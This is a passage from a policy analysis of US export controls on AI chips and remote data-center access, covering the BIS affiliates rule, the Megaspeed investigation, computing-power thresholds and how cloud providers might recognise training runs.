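The rule adds together the stakes of different listed owners. In BIS's example, listed Company A owns 35 percent of Company C and listed Company B owns 15 percent. The total is 50 percent, so C is restricted. The stricter of the two owners' licence terms apply to C, even if they come from the owner with the smaller stake. If C owns half of Company D, D is restricted as well, because BIS counts a restricted company's entire stake, even though A and B together indirectly own only 25 percent of D.

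Sellers are strictly liable, so they can break the rule without knowing who owns a customer. BIS acknowledged that searching for a name in the government's Consolidated Screening List would no longer identify every restricted company. If a seller knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but does not know how much, it must find out, obtain a licence or find an exception that applies. A significant minority stake, or directors shared with a listed company, is a red flag that calls for further investigation.

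BIS expected the main change to add about 170 licence applications a year. This figure is a poor measure of how many companies the rule affects, because a seller facing a presumption of refusal may drop the customer without applying.

The rule lasted six weeks. According to Tan, China responded to it with sweeping restrictions on exports of rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets, although American tariffs also contributed. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, and American defence manufacturers depend on them. The two governments then agreed to a one-year truce, and BIS suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November 2025.

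The suspension of the affiliates rule was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued it until 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China extended its own suspension by two months the same day. As of December 2026, a legally separate subsidiary is therefore outside the Entity List unless BIS has named it. If BIS does nothing, the affiliates rule will return in January, and a data center operator half-owned by a listed company may then need a licence for the same American server it could buy without one in December.

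### A worked example

Suppose a Singapore company wants to rent a large cluster of AI chips. A Chinese technology firm owns 45 percent of the company, and the firm's founder, a Chinese citizen, personally owns another 10 percent. Singaporean investors hold the remaining 45 percent in small stakes.

A test based on Country Group D:5 addresses would clear the company because it is in Singapore. Searching the Entity List for its name would also clear it, even if the Chinese firm were listed.

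The outcome of a nationality test depends on which owners count. The founder's direct stake of 10 percent is below the 2024 proposal's 25 percent threshold for beneficial owners. But the founder may also own part of the Chinese firm, which holds 45 percent of the customer. If the regulator multiplies stakes down the chain, owning 60 percent of the Chinese firm would add 27 percent and bring the founder's total to 37 percent. Owning 20 percent of it would bring the total to only 19 percent. The founder would reach the threshold by owning one third of the Chinese firm, so the provider needs shareholder records for that firm as well as for the customer.

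The headquarters test is harder to apply. The company is headquartered in Singapore, and no other company owns most of its shares, so it has no parent if a parent must hold a majority. If a parent is whoever can direct the company, the Chinese firm probably qualifies, because a 45 percent holder can usually outvote scattered small investors, and the founder's support would bring its share of the votes to 55 percent. The November 2026 rule requires chip exporters and data centers to investigate direct and indirect ownership or control by people in countries of concern, so they should at least discover both the firm's stake and the founder's.

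Under the affiliates rule, the result depends on who is on the Entity List, which can include individuals:

| Who is on the Entity List | Stakes that count | Result when the rule is in force |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 percent | No restriction |
| The Chinese firm | 45 percent | No automatic restriction, but a red flag |
| The Chinese firm and its founder | 55 percent | Restricted |
| The founder, who owns 20 percent of the Chinese firm | 10 percent | No automatic restriction; the founder's influence may be a red flag |
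| The founder, who owns 60 percent of the Chinese firm | 55 percent | Restricted, because the founder's majority makes the Chinese firm restricted too |

While the rule is suspended, none of these combinations restricts the Singapore company automatically.

The shareholdings don't show whether the company works for an army. The provider would need to know what the Chinese firm sells, who buys it and whether the Singapore company's computing will contribute to it.

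### Hiding the owner

The worked example assumes the provider has accurate shareholder records, but a customer that expects to fail an ownership test can change what those records show.

The easiest way for a listed company to get around the list is to start a new company, which has no history to investigate and cannot yet be listed. The affiliates rule was meant to stop this, and it works when the listed company openly owns the new one. If an employee or business partner sets up the new company instead, the listed company has no stake in it, so the rule doesn't apply.

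The listed company can also use a nominee, a person or company that holds shares in its own name for someone else. Suppose a listed firm owns 60 percent of a cloud company and transfers 15 percentage points to a friendly investor who privately agrees to vote as instructed. The listed firm's recorded stake falls to 45 percent, below the affiliates rule's threshold, but it still controls the same votes. The red flag for unknown percentages may not help, because it applies when a seller knows that a listed party has a stake but cannot determine its size. A nominee who holds all the shares can hide the fact that the listed party has a stake at all.

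BIS's use of addresses shows how difficult it is to choose which customers count as high risk. Some Entity List entries are addresses, including those of offices that provide registration services to many companies associated with diverted goods. But BIS does not extend the restriction to a company's subsidiaries just because their parent, which is not itself named on the list, uses one of those addresses. Extending it could restrict many innocent businesses that share a registration agent. A company can also avoid a listed address by registering somewhere else.

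Resellers cause a different problem, because accurate ownership records may cover the reseller rather than the company using the chips. If a Singapore reseller has Singaporean owners and rents all its chips to a company in Beijing, the reseller passes every test applied to it. The provider learns about the Beijing company only if the reseller discloses its customers.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and former Nvidia customer, is the most prominent case in which officials have had to investigate both a chip buyer and the people who may have used the chips. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Its parent company, Swiftdata, is also registered in Singapore. Liang (2026), in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*, found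 another business at Swiftdata's registered address. This justifies more questions, but it is weak evidence of concealment because small companies often register at an address where they do no work.

In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed the main steps of their investigation into Megaspeed. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 for potential export violations, after monitoring for diverted chips revealed suspicious activity. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

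On 23 November 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed, Swiftdata and five other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a blog post that quotes the rule, notes that BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim to have proved diversion. The post found no criminal charges against Megaspeed as of 24 November. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reported that Singapore's police had found no offence, but investigations there continue.

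AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) says US authorities allege that Megaspeed diverted advanced chips to China, which goes further than the wording of the listing. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026), in the *Business Times*, cites a *New York Times* report that Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips in a Johor data center for Alibaba. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026), also in the *Business Times*, reports a financing link between Alibaba and Megaspeed.

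Sending the chips to China without a licence would have been illegal, while renting them to Alibaba in Malaysia could have been legal before the November 2026 rule. But if Megaspeed had bought the chips for Alibaba and was independent only on paper, officials could argue that the real buyer was a company headquartered in China, which would have needed a licence. The financing therefore matters, because a lender can pay for a company's chips without owning any of its shares, and its stake under an ownership test would be zero.

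Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and takes export law seriously. It has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance (CNA, 2026, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*). It has also said that verifiable evidence does not support the reports about its business. Alibaba denies that Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary that BIS listed alongside Megaspeed, ever diverted restricted chips. Malaysia's trade ministry says Speedmatrix imports its own servers and chips for use in rented data centers. The ministry also denies having cleared Megaspeed (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*).

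If the chip count shows that every chip is where Megaspeed's records place it, the claim that the company shipped them to China becomes much less plausible. But the count wouldn't show whether Alibaba, another customer or nobody had used the chips. Investigators need customer contracts, payment records and access logs to find that out.

The customer tests would have given a provider little warning. Megaspeed and its parent, Swiftdata, were both registered in Singapore, and a provider would have had to know who owned Swiftdata to identify an ultimate parent anywhere else. Megaspeed was not on the Entity List until 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Swiftdata was not listed either, so the affiliates rule would not have covered Megaspeed through its parent.

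The listing still has gaps. Cheong and Liang report that Megaspeed's 2024 accounts show seven foreign subsidiaries. BIS's list has seven companies, but only four besides Megaspeed, Swiftdata and Apex, so at least three of the subsidiaries are missing from it, unless they have since closed or changed owners. The affiliates rule would automatically cover any that Megaspeed owns at least half of, but BIS has suspended that rule. Listing Apex also doesn't restrict Alibaba, because the restrictions pass only from owners to the companies they own.

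### Proposed remedies

Tan suggests applying the strictest identity checks first to companies on the Entity List and their affiliates. This would focus effort on customers officials already have evidence about, but it would not help a provider discover that a seemingly unrelated company is an affiliate. Other remedies aim to reveal such affiliations.

An ownership registry records who owns or controls each company. Britain publishes one. Singapore keeps one too, but only law enforcement and other public agencies can see it, so a foreign cloud provider cannot check a customer against it. A registry makes honest customers easier to check and gives prosecutors a false statement to pursue when someone lies. But it relies largely on companies' own reports, so a nominee who would deceive a provider can deceive the registry too. Registries also tend to leave out small stakes. Where the reporting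 threshold is 25 percent, five listed companies could own 10 percent each without appearing, although together they would meet the affiliates rule's 50 percent threshold. The registry would also leave out lenders.

Requiring resellers to disclose their end customers would help most in a case like Megaspeed's, where the main dispute is about who used the chips. BIS already asks for customer lists in its approval program for data centers and in its H200 licensing policy. A list filed in 2024 would have given investigators something to compare with the reports about Alibaba. But a list shows only whom the reseller named. Inspectors can check it against payments and access logs, but a named customer may itself be renting the chips for someone else.

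Providers could also run extra checks on new companies, such as asking for audited accounts, proof of where their money comes from and a meeting with the people in charge. These checks would expose a company with no staff or funds that wants a thousand chips. They are worse at distinguishing a well-funded shell company from a start-up, since a real AI start-up may also have no revenue, a handful of employees and one large investor. Someone could avoid the checks by buying an older company that has stopped trading. Megaspeed was nine years old when Commerce began to investigate it, so a check on its age would not have singled it out.

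## Setting a threshold for computing power

An ownership test treats a Chinese game studio that rents ten chips the same as a Chinese AI developer that rents ten thousand. Regulators use computing thresholds to tell them apart, assuming that training a powerful model requires a great deal of computing power. Tan recommends auditing customers whose rentals pass a certain size. He also suggests that BIS examine licence applications only for clusters large enough to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. He gives no number for either threshold. US rules have used several numbers since 2023, in units that are hard to compare.

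### Capacity and total use

A threshold can apply to the capacity of a customer's chips, meaning how fast they can compute, or to the total computing used to train one model. A provider knows the capacity when it signs the contract, but it can only estimate the total until the job ends, because the total depends on how long and how hard the customer runs the chips.

Export rules measure capacity in total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it for a single chip:

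TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of combined multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula doubles it because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Most AI chips handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so the formula gives the same TPP for both. If the results differ, the highest one counts.

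Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that speed assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips some zeros. BIS uses the speed without sparsity, which is about 989 trillion. Multiplying by 16, the bit length, gives 15,830 TPP. The November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million TPP is therefore about 758 H100s, but a compliance officer who used the data sheet's speed would get 379.

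| Nvidia chip | 16-bit speed without sparsity (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Chips in 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, plug-in card version | 756 | 12,100 | 991 |
| H100, standard server version | 989 | 15,830 | 758 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,830 | 758 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 60,000 | 200 |

The GB300 scores so high because Nvidia sped up its 4-bit arithmetic, which gives a TPP of 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. At 16 bits it would score 40,000. Developers mostly train at 16 or 8 bits, so the official figure overstates what the chip adds to training. TPP also doesn't account for memory. The H200 has 141 gigabytes to the H100's 80 and runs large models faster, yet the two chips have the same TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 limits for sales to China also covered memory speed, and their ceiling of 21,000 TPP per chip allowed the H200 but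 not the B200.

Total use is a count of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications in a training run. Engineers estimate it for a language model with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mainly the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: one multiplication and one addition to produce an output, and about four more operations to calculate how to adjust the weights.

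DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a Chinese model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion to process each token. The formula therefore gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would overstate the total by a factor of about 18.

A provider usually doesn't know the model's size, but it can estimate the total computation from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the number of seconds they run and the share of peak speed they achieve, called utilisation. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported 38 to 43 percent utilisation on up to 16,000 H100s. The estimates below assume 40 percent of the 16-bit speed. A developer that trains at 8 bits, as DeepSeek did for much of V3, can get more computation from the same chips in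 the same time.

### The numbers in US rules

| Rule | Threshold | Size in H100s | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26 operations to train one model | 32,500 running for 90 days | Identifying models that could assist cyberattacks |
| The same order | A cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second | 101,000 | Identifying clusters that could train such models quickly |
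| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient | 1,700 a year | Sparing small buyers a worldwide licence requirement |
| November 2026 rule | 12 million TPP | 758 | Separating "significant" remote computing from small rentals |

Biden's 2023 order set the threshold for reporting foreign customers' training runs at 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had reached that level when he signed the order, so the reports would have concerned future models. A separate reporting duty on American developers started at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal contained no fixed number. Commerce would have published the technical conditions separately, which would have let it update them.

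The order required a report only if a foreign customer's model met both main tests. Training had to take more than 10^26 operations, and it had to run on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data center with links faster than 100 gigabits per second. A customer could therefore avoid a report by failing either test. For example, 50,000 H100s reach only about half the cluster threshold at 16 bits, but they can complete 10^26 operations in around two months. The order did not specify a bit length, however, and counting 8-bit operations would double the cluster's official speed and bring the same 50,000 chips almost exactly to the threshold.

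The AI Diffusion Rule based its threshold on computing capacity because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to control where companies built large clusters. BIS noted that leading developers were increasing the scale of their largest training runs several times over each year, and it wanted the clusters big enough for that work to be in places with a low risk of diversion. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) lists three new exceptions to the rule's licence requirement. One, for low processing performance, let limited amounts of computing power go anywhere except arms-embargoed countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The limit was 26.9 million TPP per recipient per calendar year. Because it reset each January, a company could have received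 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 the next month, and could have held 5,100 after three years. For model weights, the rule used the total computation used in training, and covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

The November 2026 threshold of 12 million TPP limits the computing power that a data center supplies at one time, so the allowance does not grow each year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the rule, says the rule is designed to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip restrictions, but does not explain the choice of 12 million. The chip restrictions have no minimum quantity, so the threshold is best understood as an allowance for small renters. It is far too low to be an estimate of what a frontier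 model requires. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, less than a hundredth of the cluster threshold in Biden's order.

All four Chinese leases with published chip counts are well above the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan total 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold, and its 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia total 360 million. If ByteDance's planned 36,000 Blackwell chips are equivalent to B200s, that cluster would have about 1.3 billion. The smallest, INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia, has roughly 83 million. BIS could have set the threshold five times higher and still covered all four.

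### Training runs above and below the threshold

At 40 percent utilisation, 758 H100s deliver 3 × 10^17 operations per second, or 2.3 × 10^24 in 90 days. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. INF Tech's 2,300 chips, if they are equivalent to B200s, deliver about 1.6 × 10^25 in 90 days. The table compares both clusters with known training runs. The totals for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are Epoch AI's estimates, because OpenAI and xAI have not published them. The others come from the formula and the developers' figures.

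| Training run | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s | Time on 2,300 B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 months | 18 days |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.2 years | 4 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 years | 7 months |
| The 10^26 threshold | 10^26 | 10.6 years | 18 months |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 53 years | 7.7 years |

Tan's statement that INF Tech has orders of magnitude too few chips to train a new frontier model is roughly right if the comparison is Grok 4. Training Grok 4 in 90 days would take about 71,000 B200s, which is 31 times as many as INF Tech rents, or about one and a half orders of magnitude more. The gap would be two orders of magnitude for a run of 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. The largest runs of 2026 may be that big, but developers rarely publish how much compute they use.

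Tan's statement is wrong, however, if the comparison is with the leading Chinese model of two years ago. INF Tech's cluster could complete DeepSeek-V3's training in under three weeks, and DeepSeek-V3 was close to the best American models on many benchmarks when it came out. The cluster could also match the estimated computing power used to train GPT-4 in four months. Whether 2,300 chips are a concern depends on whether Washington wants to keep Chinese developers from overtaking the frontier or from following a year or two behind it.

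The DeepSeek-V3 figures also show that the 12 million threshold, though low, still allows serious training. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with the same computing speed but slower links between chips. Together they have 32 million TPP, so a data center that rented them to DeepSeek today would be over the threshold. But DeepSeek reported using a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, which 758 chips could provide in 153 days. DeepSeek could therefore have stayed under the threshold by training for five months instead of two. At Jarvislabs' price for large H200 clusters, that many chip-hours would cost about $9 million.

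A capacity threshold delays a customer in this position, which matters in a fast-moving industry, but it doesn't prevent the training. A threshold for total use would catch the slow run if the provider could tell that all five months of computing had been used to train one model.

### Abilities that need less computing

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold covers less and less of what it originally did. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 by November 2026. A customer just under the 12 million threshold could perform that many operations in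 five months.

The estimate is very uncertain. The study's halving time ranges from 5 to 14 months, and at 14 months the same ability would still have needed 1.6 × 10^25 operations in November 2026. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested many of the innovations separately and found that most of the gain came from a few changes that help large training runs more than small ones. A customer kept to a few hundred chips would then benefit less than average.

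A customer can also use less computing power by starting with somebody else's model. DeepSeek made R1, which works through a problem in steps before answering, by training V3 further with rewards for correct answers. The company reported in a 2025 *Nature* paper that this took 512 H800s and about $294,000. Those chips come to 8.1 million TPP, so a data center could have rented them to DeepSeek without passing the November 2026 threshold. R1 alarmed Washington much more than V3 had. Training V3 was the expensive part, but DeepSeek had published V3's weights, so any other customer could have started from them for free.

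Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can take even less computing power. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes training a published Chinese model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 problems with worked solutions from a Google model. The job took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or roughly 10^19 FLOP. The resulting model beat o1-preview, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, on competition mathematics. No usable threshold could catch a job that size, because thousands of students and small companies rent as much computing power every day. But the results were narrow. The method brought out an ability in mathematics that the original model largely had already, and training that original model had taken far more computing power.

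### One customer or all of them

The November 2026 rule could apply its threshold to each customer separately or to all of a data center's covered customers together. Law firms word it differently. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the rule as covering a data center that supplies more than 12 million TPP to "an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) both use the plural "companies".

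Suppose a data center in Johor rents 100 H100s to each of ten Chinese start-ups. Each start-up has 1.6 million TPP, and together they have 15.8 million. If the threshold applies to customers' combined computing power, the operator exceeds it even though none of its customers could train a large model. If it applies to each customer separately, the operator could rent 700 H100s to each of fifty Chinese customers without reaching it. Those 35,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days if the fifty customers were secretly one.

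Adding Chinese customers' computing power together fits BIS's stated aim better because customers couldn't use front companies to stay under the threshold within a single data center. The operator would only need to work out which customers are Chinese, not which are connected. This would disadvantage small customers, since an operator near the threshold may turn away the next Chinese start-up whatever its size. Counting each customer separately would be fairer to them, but BIS would then have to say whether two subsidiaries of one parent count as one customer.

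Computing power is also hard to count when customers share hardware. Many providers keep a common pool of chips and assign them to customers as jobs arrive. A Chinese customer might have the right to use any of 2,000 chips but never use more than 500 at once. TPP measures what chips can do, so the customer's total could depend on the contract, the customer's peak use or the size of the pool. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the chips that serve Chinese and other covered customers separate from the rest. A separate cluster of 700 H100s, for example, would be easy to count. The firm considers the threshold and the method of adding up computing power key issues for the public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

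### Linked data centers

A customer could rent 700 chips in each of several buildings, so the rule also counts computing power across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster summarizes these as facilities networked, including through digital links, to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Under this definition, unlike the one in Biden's order, three buildings that a cloud company runs as one region probably count as one.

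Two sites with the same owner but separate management are harder to classify. An operator might have data centers in Johor and nearby Batam, Indonesia, and sell capacity in each independently. If it never moves jobs between them, the sites do not balance workloads and are arguably not linked. But a customer could rent 700 H100s at each and connect them with its own software, so that both sites work on one model and exchange copies of its weights. The phrase "digital links" might cover this arrangement, but BIS cannot have meant that any connection is enough, because almost every data center is connected to the internet.

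The definition is least useful when the sites belong to different companies. A customer with 700 H100s at each of three providers has 33 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold, while each provider supplies only 11 million. The duty to get a licence depends on what the parties to a chip sale know, and none of these providers can ordinarily learn about the other two leases. Providers treat customer lists as trade secrets, and the customer has no reason to volunteer the information.

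A provider also can't see chips a customer owns. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that, according to SemiAnalysis's data, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. A cluster at the 12 million threshold draws roughly one megawatt, so that is enough for well over a thousand such clusters. A developer could do most of a training run on its own chips and rent only what it lacked. Even if every provider reported regularly to the government, the total would leave out these chips.

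A customer could stay below the threshold by splitting its computing across separate rentals of just under 758 H100s each. Training a model with 10^26 operations in 90 days would take 43 such rentals. INF Tech would need seven to replace its present cluster, and a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would need two. The low threshold makes it very awkward to hide a frontier training run, but hiding a much smaller one is still fairly easy.

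### Training across distant sites

Dividing a rental helps a developer only if the chips can still work together on one model. Until recently, that was hard over long distances. In ordinary training, each group of chips processes its own share of the data, and all the groups combine their results before the next step begins. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, each exchange involves about 140 gigabytes. If a step takes ten seconds, the link between two sites has to carry more than 100 gigabits per second.

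*DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, describes an alternative in which each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it independently for hundreds of steps. The sites then average the changes in their weights and continue from the result. With an exchange every 500 steps, the same 70-billion-parameter model needs an average of about 0.2 gigabits per second, which a good office internet connection can carry.

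Each site needs enough memory for the whole model, and training typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 14 H100s at each site, and one with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion needs about 134. Both fit easily within a rental of 700 chips.

Research in 2025 reduced the penalties of training a model across separate sites. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev, Rush and colleagues, 2025) cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold, with similar results, by having sites exchange a few parts of the model at a time while training continued and compressing the numbers they sent. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston, Dery and colleagues, 2025) found that the loss of quality from training at separate sites shrinks as models get larger. Its largest models had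 about 10 billion parameters, so applying the finding to frontier models is an extrapolation.

Larger demonstrations followed in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026) reported training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Biden's order would not have counted those regions as one cluster. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the ordinary internet, by participants who could join and leave. The formula gives 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP for that run, about a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's total and a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4.

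Those participants had a harder task than a company with three long leases would, because the company would have identical chips at each site, staff to manage them and money for fast connections. Google had already trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, using its own high-speed network. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) concluded that, with the right network, a developer could spread even a very large run over sites thousands of kilometers apart at a modest extra cost. It considered companies planning their own sites to find enough electricity, not customers hiding from a regulator. Nobody has publicly trained a model on 43 small clusters from unrelated providers, and a developer that tried would have to negotiate 43 contracts, each of which could get it noticed. The existing methods are probably good enough for two or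 three clusters.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this kind of division "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting a cash deposit to stay below the amount a bank must report. Structuring deposits is itself a crime, so prosecutors don't have to prove where the money came from. The lawyers' summaries of the November 2026 rule don't suggest a similar offence for splitting a rental. Kryś and colleagues still expect export controls to be useful, because a divided training run needs at least as many chips as a concentrated one.

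### Choosing and updating the number

A fixed computing threshold will cover more customers each year as the industry grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. It also estimates that a threshold that moves with the industry, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far, would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year. Chips are changing just as quickly, and with each new generation a customer can use fewer of them before reaching a fixed threshold.

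Raising the threshold makes sense if the purpose is to keep a rival away from the frontier of AI, because the frontier keeps advancing. It makes less sense if the purpose is to limit a particular ability, such as finding software flaws to attack. Models need less computing power each year to gain such an ability, so the threshold ought to fall. A single threshold cannot serve both the 2024 proposal, which addressed the risk of cyberattacks, and the November 2026 rule, which is meant to back up a restriction on chips.

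*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using computing power only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve closer study. Computing power is easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. If computing power is only a first filter, the threshold can be low, because crossing it leads only to closer study. The argument is weaker for the November 2026 rule, which requires a licence once the threshold is crossed.

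*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating developers according to features of the company, such as its spending on AI research, instead of focusing on individual models. The proposal was designed with American developers in mind. Applied to foreign cloud customers, a measure of total spending would include every lease, so a developer would gain nothing by dividing its rentals. For a listed company such as Tencent, a regulator could start with the published accounts. INF Tech, however, is a private start-up, and a cloud provider can see neither its accounts nor its contracts with other providers.

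## Recognising a training run and its purpose

A provider can apply a training threshold only if it knows that a customer is training a model. The 2024 proposed rule would also have required the provider to judge whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, usually without seeing the model.

### The definition in the 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted reports on foreign customers training large AI models whose "potential capabilities" might serve "malicious cyber-enabled activity". Its definition of such a model combined a technical test with a test of what the model could do.

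A model met the technical test if it met the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or had other "technical parameters of concern", a term BIS did not define. A dual-use foundation model has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data and works in many contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as automatically finding and exploiting software flaws or helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model still falls in this category if it has safeguards against dangerous uses.

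To meet the ability test, a model only had to be able to aid or automate some aspect of malicious cyber activity. BIS listed these examples:

- social engineering, which means tricking people into giving an attacker access
- finding vulnerabilities in software
- denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic
- data poisoning, which corrupts the data another system learns from
- choosing and ranking targets
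- producing or spreading disinformation
- controlling compromised machines remotely

Almost any capable language model would qualify, because a model that can write a convincing business letter can also write a fraudulent one. In practice, which models counted depended on technical conditions that BIS had not yet written but planned to publish in interpretive rules. Any model that met those conditions would count. They might include the amount of computing used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data.

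Companies therefore had to comment on a definition whose main criterion was missing. Two law firms warned that without narrow technical limits the definition could include any sufficiently large model (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* and Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order*). BIS received 522 comments on the proposal, some with alternative definitions of a "large AI model", according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024).

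In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, a submission from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise and Dohmen asked BIS to explain more clearly what risk it wanted to address by monitoring AI models. They said BIS would also have to decide which capabilities mattered and what "large" meant, and suggested a computing threshold for size. BSA, a software industry group, wanted customer checks for AI to focus on the most capable models.

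The proposal also defined training broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, with no minimum length. If BIS had based the technical conditions on the computing used in pre-training, a customer who fine-tuned a large published model for half an hour could have counted as training a covered model. The proposal applied even to transactions that "could result" in such training. Read literally, that might include leasing a large cluster for inference, since the customer could later train on the same chips.

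### What a provider can see

Providers told BIS that they could not supply much of the information it wanted. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comments on Bureau of Industry and Security* said providers generally cannot see customers' workloads or evaluate their models. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) said providers lack ready access to information about customers' training practices.

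Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, agree that providers normally cannot inspect code and data. But they found that providers already hold a good deal of other information, which they collect to send bills and keep their machines running:

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
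| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip's processor and memory are | Some providers collect it | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and training settings | No | The provider does not normally see them |

Heim and colleagues conclude that this is probably enough to recognise large-scale training and estimate how much computing it used. The industry's objection is stronger about the model's abilities, which do not appear in billing or power data.

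Billing records alone can rule out a large training run for many customers, even when the provider does not know what they used the chips for. For example, 100 H100s rented for three days can perform about 10^22 operations at 40 percent utilisation, roughly a three-hundredth of the operations used to train DeepSeek-V3.

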